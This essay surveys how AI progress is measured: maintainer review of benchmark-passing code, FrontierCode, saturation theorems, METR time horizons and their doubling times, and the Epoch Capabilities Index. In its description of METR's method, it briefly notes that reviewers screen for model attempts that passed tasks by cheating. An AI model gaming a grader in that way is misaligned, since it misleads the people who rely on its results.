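Even a fair automated test checks only whether code works. A programmer who maintains a project also wants the code to be readable, to follow the project's conventions and to leave unrelated parts alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference these extra requirements make. "PR" stands for pull request, and merging one means accepting it into the project's code.

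Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how subjective the decision is. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

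The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They rejected some changes for poor style and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in style than the Claude models' code.

METR does not treat this result as a fixed limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the maintainers' complaints. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

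The study's result on rates of improvement matters more for the question of pace, but it is weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the score. The study is therefore strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models' code was, but little evidence on whether the benchmark overstated how fast the models were improving. The study also cannot rule out contamination, since maintainers would probably accept a fix that a model had memorised from their own project.

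FrontierCode turns this kind of review into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues described the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. For each task they listed criteria and marked some as blocking, meaning they would reject any change that failed one. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Automated tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

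One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of longer warnings, and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so an ordinary test would have passed the solution. But the maintainer had made it a blocking criterion that every line go through the function, because if someone later changed the function, the first line of a warning could end up in a different place from the rest.

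The score depends heavily on which tasks are included. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's announcement emphasised the lowest figure, as evidence that the benchmark was far from saturated. A writer who wanted to show that AI could already produce professional code could have quoted the 51.8% instead.

### Why rivals seem to catch up on a percentage scale

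A maximum score affects comparisons between companies as well as comparisons over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any score with a maximum, the gap between a big spender and a small one must eventually close, however far apart their budgets grow.

They compare a developer that spends exponentially more on training with one whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the effective computation behind each one's models grows exponentially, but at different rates. After *t* years it is *C₀bᵗ* for the big spender and *C₀aᵗ* for the small one, where *b* > *a* > 1. Let *P*(*C*) be the score of a model trained with effective computation *C*, and suppose that *P* is smooth and never falls as *C* grows. The theorem states that if *P* has an upper bound, then

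*P*(*C₀bᵗ*) − *P*(*C₀aᵗ*) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

Both scores rise or stay level, and neither can pass the bound, so both approach the same maximum. The big spender gets close to it sooner and then has little room to improve while the other catches up.

On a measure without an upper bound, the gap between the two developers need not close. Under a mild condition on how smoothly the measure grows, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. Many natural measures grow faster. Suppose the error rate *e* falls as a power of computation, so that *e* = *kC*⁻ᵅ, with *k* and *α* positive constants. The benchmark score is 1 − *e*, which cannot exceed 100%. But log(1/*e*), which counts the orders of magnitude by which errors have fallen, equals *α* log *C* − log *k* and has no maximum. On that measure the gap is *αt* log(*b*/*a*), which grows every year.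 The big spender's models may make a tenth as many errors as the small spender's, and later a hundredth, while both score above 99%.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI models. One checks the model's code every few hours of work and wants each piece to be correct. This engineer will eventually see hardly any difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can complete with an acceptable risk of failure, and keeps benefiting from the better model.

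They also published a rough projection based on METR's time horizon. They assumed that the two developers were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and that the small spender follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give the following figures.

| Date | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Small spender's success | Gap in points | Leader's horizon, as a multiple of the small spender's |
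|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 51% | 29% | 22 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 89% | 56% | 33 | 9 |
| March 2030 | 99% | 87% | 12 | 43 |
| March 2033 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3 | 210 |

Fogelson and colleagues call this a stylised estimate, not a forecast. The estimate shows that the theorem applies only in the long run. The gap in success rates widens for several years before it closes, so a growing lead on a percentage scale today would not contradict the theorem. For the gap to close, the small spender must also keep benefiting from new chips and algorithms, which would be harder if the leading companies kept their methods secret.

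Playing against humans is already a saturated benchmark for chess programs. Even a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so programs no longer differ in how often they beat people, though stronger programs can still beat weaker ones.

Converging scores near the top of a percentage benchmark are weak evidence that the companies are converging. Converting SWE-bench Verified scores to orders of magnitude would not settle the question. The test has 500 problems, so each failure is worth 0.2 points, and it could barely distinguish a model that fails one time in a thousand from one that fails one time in ten thousand. Dozens of faulty problems make the comparison hopeless. Comparing such models would require a much larger and cleaner test, or a measure such as task length.

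### Replacing a worn-out test

Developers disagree about what to do with the old benchmark. OpenAI wanted everyone to drop it, but Anthropic was still publishing scores on it four months later, and Epoch AI has kept its page up with the warning label. The benchmark still has some value as a record because it covers models from 2024 onwards. METR criticizes such benchmarks but does not claim that they carry no information or that people should stop using them to compare models.

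Cognition has already replaced its own test with FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026. The new version draws on 55% more projects than before and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition ran eight models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
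| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The new version separates models much more clearly. The gap between the best and worst scores was 11 points on version 1.1 and is 28 on version 2.0. This also makes the competition look less close. Kimi K3 was 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and is 28 behind on the new one, although neither model changed.

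Extra blocking criteria can lower scores sharply. If a task has ten and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, the model passes 35% of the time. With 14 criteria, the pass rate falls to 23%. The model is the same in both cases, so the lower score doesn't reflect a change in ability.

Improving the test made its scores hard to compare over time. In June, Anthropic reported 29.3% for Fable 5 on the hardest 50 tasks of the first version. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Because each score comes from a different version of the test, neither the rise from 29.3% to 54.6% nor the fall to 45.5% measures progress.

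Scores from the eight models tested on both versions allow only a rough comparison between the versions. Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its old score and Kimi K3 kept 40%, so no single conversion factor would work. A more complicated formula based on the score alone would also fail, because SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 but lower on version 2.0. Some of that reversal may be chance, but the two versions probably also test somewhat different skills.

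Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the FrontierCode tasks. Keeping them private protects them from contamination but also stops outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited the public benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than other leading tests, but few people outside Cognition can check that figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

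Analysts who want both a hard test and a long record can run older models on the new version of the benchmark, if companies still offer those models. They can also use statistics to place many overlapping benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI does with its capability index.

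## The METR time horizon and its several doubling times

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so in principle it cannot saturate as SWE-bench Verified did. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its plot of horizons against release dates soon became one of the best-known charts of AI progress. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists have used the chart to claim that AGI is close, and people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of coming disaster. The tasks used to measure the horizon cover only programming and AI research.

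METR's work has produced several doubling times for AI time horizons: seven months, 196 days, 131 days and 3.6 months. The figure depends on which models the calculation covers and which tasks those models attempted.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The set it used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, grouped by similarity into 79 families, and the tasks take a person from about a second to nearly 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

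METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

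METR then connects each AI model to software that lets it run commands and has it attempt every task six to eight times. A scoring program marks each attempt pass or fail, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It is equivalent to

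*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. It falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones. When *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and fails most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family so that 20 similar tasks don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

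The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays from METR's report that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a slope *β* of about 0.8, and the curve predicts 66% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to how long the task takes a person, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR advises thinking of the human times as those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, since someone who already knew the code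 would be quicker.

### What a stricter success rate changes

GPT-5's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. In early 2026, a company that needed four successes in five would therefore have seen a model that could handle about an hour's work, while headlines reported half a day.

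Some work requires a success rate much higher than 80%. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, writes that some tasks become worth automating only at 98% or higher. Extending GPT-5's curve to 98% gives a time horizon of about 70 seconds, though the data cannot support extrapolating that far. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon could be zero.

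METR reports that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures for a model come from one curve with two adjustable numbers and, as Kwa points out, are not fully independent. Barry found that a version of the curve with the same slope for every model predicted unseen results best. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate regardless of the data.

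The length of the 80% horizon is also in dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and by this analysis the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Barry's alternative curves, by contrast, mostly raised recent 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. A tenfold error would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to delegate today, but less to a forecaster, because it amounts to only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the fastest of METR's rates.

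People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human reliability as the standard instead of a fixed success rate. It defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Over two years, those rates would mean growth of about 6,000-fold and 12-fold, though both come from the same test results.

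The new horizon is the point where the model's curve crosses the human one. On a log-odds scale both curves are straight lines, and if their slopes are nearly equal, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If the lines are parallel and the model's is higher, the horizon is infinite. The measure therefore depends heavily on how often people fail, and Kwa says METR's contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The 1.9-month figure is reasonable for judging when models overtake those contractors, but it is fragile as a general rate of progress.

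### The starting date and the task set

Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend the most important number in the original study, which found that the time horizon doubled every six to seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to the task set and removed flawed ones. With the revised set, the doubling time was about 196 days over the whole record. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reported a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

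| Tasks | Models counted | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 11-fold |
| January 2026 set | Whole record | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Original set | From 2023 | 165 days | 21-fold |
| January 2026 set | From 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| November 2026 update | Recent trend | about 3.6 months | 100-fold |

The last column is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into two years, which is 3.7 at a doubling time of 196 days, 5.6 at 131 days and 6.7 at 3.6 months. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start, then two years later they could do 13-hour tasks (just over a day and a half of work) at the slowest of these rates and 100-hour tasks (two and a half working weeks) at the fastest.

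Moving the start from 2019 to 2023 made measured progress about 50% faster. Changing the tasks while keeping the 2023 start made it 26% faster. Little of the 26% increase came from the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated time horizon rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, about a seventh of a doubling. Most of it must have come from new estimates for the other models.

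Choosing a later starting date need not be biased, since someone forecasting next year has good reason to prefer the recent rate if the trend really sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found faster progress, mainly in programming and mathematics. But the recent rate may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January revision, calculated growth of about tenfold a year for recent models, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning and predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's figure ten months later, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

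### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon can be any length, but METR's task set limits how long a horizon it can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR therefore had few tasks left for measuring models that could already do most of these.

The confidence interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon extended to 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the set. METR computes the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks and attempts from the existing ones and refitting the curve. Only 19 tasks took longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Some draws therefore contained few long tasks that the model had failed, so the fitted curve fell to 50% success only at lengths far beyond any task in the set.

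The estimate also depends on the curve fitted to the data, and Barry tested how much. A logistic curve treats success on very short tasks as almost certain, so a few stray failures there make its slope gentler. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could drop more steeply. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

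Other choices moved the number as well:

- METR corrected a mistake in March 2026. Its software had penalised steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.
- Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the model is simply good at that kind of problem.
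- The longest tasks are probably shorter than they look, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Most of these changes point downwards for the 50% horizon, though Barry found that reasonable choices generally stayed inside METR's very wide intervals.

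A small task set is also easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, even unintentionally. A commenter agreed that single measurements are noisy and easy to game, but replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. Kwa, replying to abstractapplic (2025) in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that METR had made as few tasks as it could because good ones are so expensive, and that it had already spent over $150,000.

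An error in a model's time horizon distorts the estimated doubling time less over a longer period. Suppose the latest model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling. Over seven years at 196 days per doubling, there are 13 doublings, so the true doubling time lies between 182 and 212 days. Over two years at 131 days per doubling, the same error gives a range of 111 to 160 days. Over the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it makes speed almost impossible to estimate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the whole chart is good enough for a trend over several years but too noisy for anything shorter. Kwa agrees that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

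By May METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so its time horizon measure no longer provided an independent comparison of the most capable models.

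### The November update

Kinniment and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks for the November update. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The doubling time implied by the 27 hours depends on which earlier estimate it is compared with. Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives little more than one doubling in the nine months to November, which would suggest a sharp slowdown. The 7 hours 11 minutes that Opus 4.6 scored on private tasks gives a doubling time of about five months, and the one-hour estimate from March 2025 gives about four. None of these is a fair estimate, because the tasks changed in between and the early figure for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. METR's 3.6 months comes from a trend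 across models and is a better guide than any pair of them.

The new figure is also awkward for people who revised their forecasts after Opus 4.6. In March Cotra replaced a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 with a guess of more than 100 hours, but the November measurement is much closer to the original forecast. The revision may still have been right, because Cotra was guessing about tasks like those in the old set, and the new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length. But the change shows how one noisy estimate can alter an informed observer's view of the pace.

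METR also added tasks that call for judgment and that a program cannot grade. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives no trend for either task. Sayash Kapoor, whose team had tested GPT-5, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

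These results fit what METR had seen in June, when Mythos 5, given an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. They are good evidence that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. They are much weaker evidence about how fast models are improving, because the score is zero when no design is useful, whether models are far from the standard or just short of it. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

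### Exponential growth or a chain of S-curves

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth in hours. Nguyen and Fithian, the statisticians who found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, offer another interpretation. They gave each task a hidden difficulty and each model an ability, so that a model's log-odds of success depend on its ability minus the task's difficulty. They tested the fit by repeatedly withholding a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Their method was more accurate than the shared-slope version of METR's on all 12 measures.

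The models' abilities, plotted directly and suitably rescaled, almost coincided with METR's horizons on its logarithmic chart. The same line can therefore describe ability rising by roughly equal steps or task length rising exponentially. Observers who call progress steady and those who call it explosive may be reading the same points against different axis labels. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a stronger philosophical objection, arguing that without an interval scale nobody can establish that AI capability itself is growing exponentially. That is a fair limit on the claim about capability, but the growth in task length, measured in hours, does not depend on such a scale.

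Observers also disagree about whether the growth will continue. A model proposed in February 2026 fits METR's data with successive S-curves instead of one exponential. In an S-curve, growth speeds up, slows down and then stops. If one method of improving AI stops yielding gains just as another starts to yield them, the combined record can look exponential for years, but in this model growth continues only as long as new methods keep arriving.

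METR responds to the claim that progress follows a single S-curve by saying that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted ceiling, but it is a weaker argument against a chain of S-curves, which can match an exponential arbitrarily closely. Past horizons alone cannot show which path progress is following, as the title of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* suggests. A prediction that the current curve will soon bend can be tested, and the November figure gives it no support so far.

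The trend could also bend upwards. Kwa sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth must become faster than exponential at some point. It is hard to estimate how much faster. In one forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing only the setting for this speedup moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

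The writer Nathan Witkin accepts that models have improved on METR's tasks, but in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* he complains that people who post the chart imply or openly claim that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR itself had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of ordinary work that tidy tests leave out. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

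METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa adds that companies can train on any automatically graded task, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overestimating models. Kwa also cites SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and Kwa does not know why it failed to predict success.

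METR defends the trend by noting that it found similar exponential growth in other fields. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses, since many of their task lengths are guesses, they are no more realistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, agreement among the benchmarks adds little support for the trend.

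Witkin's objection is strongest against using the horizon to predict which jobs AI can do. The doubling time depends on whether performance on messy work is falling further behind, since a constant gap would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the rate unchanged. Naam argues that the gap is widening, based on work inside AI companies.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people also affect every horizon. When ErnestScribbler allowed for these errors, the confidence intervals on horizons widened by 14%. METR had also left out failed human attempts. Treating them as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had already acknowledged that including failures would lengthen the task times, but METR excluded them because so many had irrelevant causes.

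Doubling times barely moved, which agrees with Kwa's view that the long trend is robust. That trend covers such a large range of task lengths that even a bad error in the longest tasks would change it little. Suppose METR's times are right up to one hour but three times too long at 12 hours. The measured rise from 3 seconds to 12 hours would then be a rise to only 4 hours. That is 12.2 doublings instead of 13.8, so the doubling time would be 13% longer than METR calculated. Between one hour and 12 hours on METR's scale, there would be only two doublings instead of 3.6, and the doubling time would be 79% longer.

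Errors in task length could therefore distort the estimate of the recent acceleration more than the long-run trend. Kwa's note relays this concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, who observed that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR consistently misjudged how long those tasks take people, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The same could have happened if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

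## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the question of acceleration

Unlike METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on dozens of benchmarks, so it keeps working when one of them saturates. Analysts have therefore used it to ask whether overall AI progress is speeding up. Some have concluded that the pace roughly doubled in 2024. Some have found that it rose again in spring 2026, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, while others found nothing unusual that spring. Measured by pretraining loss, OpenAI's models barely improved between early 2023 and late 2025, then began improving about seven times faster.

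### How many benchmarks become one score

The index rests on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. As in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, each model has an ability, *θ*, and each test a difficulty, *b*. Each benchmark also has a discrimination, *a*, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI sets out the formula for a mathematics index built on the same principle. The chance of success is a logistic function of *a*(*θ* − *b*):

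*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce the models' actual scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but they can still be compared through models released in between, which took both older and newer tests.

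Take two imaginary benchmarks with a discrimination of 0.2, an easy one with difficulty 125 and a hard one with difficulty 155.

| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 95% | 5% |
| 155 | 99.8% | 50% |

The models improve by 15 points on the index at each step. Someone who watched only the easy benchmark would see a gain of 45 percentage points followed by one of 5, and might report a slowdown. On the hard benchmark, the same models gain 5 percentage points and then 45, which looks like a breakthrough.

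On these two benchmarks, each additional index point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.22. That adds 5 percentage points to a score of around 50% but almost nothing to a score of 99%. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 index points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The index's zero and the size of its points are conventions. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the discriminations. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130. Ratios between gains don't depend on these conventions, so an analyst can say that one year's gain was twice another's. But that comparison depends on the logistic formula, since a different curve could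 keep the same ranking and space the models differently.

### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four metrics for acceleration. Two were the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the other two for the study: a mathematics index from several sets of contest and research problems, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

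Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric.

| Curve | Pace of progress it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump and change of slope between them |
| A line with at most one bend, placed by a statistical criterion | Constant, except for one possible change |
| A line with an added logarithmic term | Rising, by less and less each year |
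| Quadratic | Rising by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rising, at a rate set by the exponent |
| Exponential | Rising by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rising to infinity at a finite date |

For METR's horizon, which was already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that hours grow faster than exponentially.

A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, whether or not anything has sped up. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the following six months. It then added the next observation, refitted all the curves and measured the errors again, repeating these steps to the end of the record. Epoch also tried other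 forecast lengths, but it had decided beforehand that six months would be the main one.

The choice of models could also have affected the result. A company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster, even if its best score rises at the same rate. Epoch's main conclusions held across four versions of the data: only models that set a record, only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score on each day, and the best score with straight lines drawn between records.

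Progress accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the three metrics best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the growth rate rose by 90% on the ECI starting in April 2024, and by 40% on METR's time horizon starting in October 2024.

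Several of the other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch says it cannot determine a growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because the two lines imply that progress changed speed once and has been steady since, while a hyperbolic curve implies that it is still speeding up, without limit. The study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence on whether it is still speeding up. It also does not isolate the cause, because models began to reason at length at about the time that companies increased reinforcement learning and let models use more computation per answer.

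WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the acceleration may be confined to the kinds of work companies train for. Alternatively, Epoch suggests, the benchmark may have too little data from before reasoning models, only about a year, to detect a change of slope.

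Epoch also cautions that the three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because a program can check the answer. The three metrics are not fully independent, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement does not show that progress has accelerated on tasks such as drafting contracts or planning a project.

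### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The company computes its own version of the index from both internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The scores of its earlier models had followed an almost straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of the change in pace, which depend on the endpoint chosen for the earlier trend.

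| Earlier trend ends at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the breakpoint hardly changes the earlier rate, because many models determine it. The later rate depends mostly on Mythos Preview, and the breakpoint determines how much time that model's gain is spread over. Suppose Mythos Preview scored 6 points above the old trend. If the breakpoint is Opus 4.5, the gain is spread over four and a half months, which adds about 16 points a year to the old rate and roughly doubles it. If the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, the gain is spread over two months, which adds 36 points a year and more than triples the old rate.

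Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gives a gain of about 8 points over Opus 4.6, which is six months of progress at the old rate. A speed-up of 4.28 times would mean 8.6 months of progress in two months. The difference may come from a slight error in reading the chart, or Anthropic's fitted line may pass below Opus 4.6's own score.

The range is too wide for forecasting. If METR's horizon had been doubling every three months and sped up in proportion, it would double every 1.6 months at the low end and every 0.7 months at the high end. Over seven months, it would grow about 21-fold or 1,000-fold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* projected an intermediate case of one doubling a month from an estimated 87 hours in April, which would reach tasks of more than five working years by the end of 2026. It described this outcome as unlikely and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier. METR's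 November figure of up to 27 hours is far below even the slower path.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but was close to trend on Epoch's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while advanced mathematics counts for more in Epoch's. A reader objected that both results came from the same data. Epoch had not published a score for the model, and the estimate of about 161 was converted from Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale.

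If the reader is right, the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison, and a different mix of tests cannot explain it. Anthropic's models had been behind the leaders on Epoch's index, so a jump above the company's own trend may have done little more than bring it up to the industry trend.

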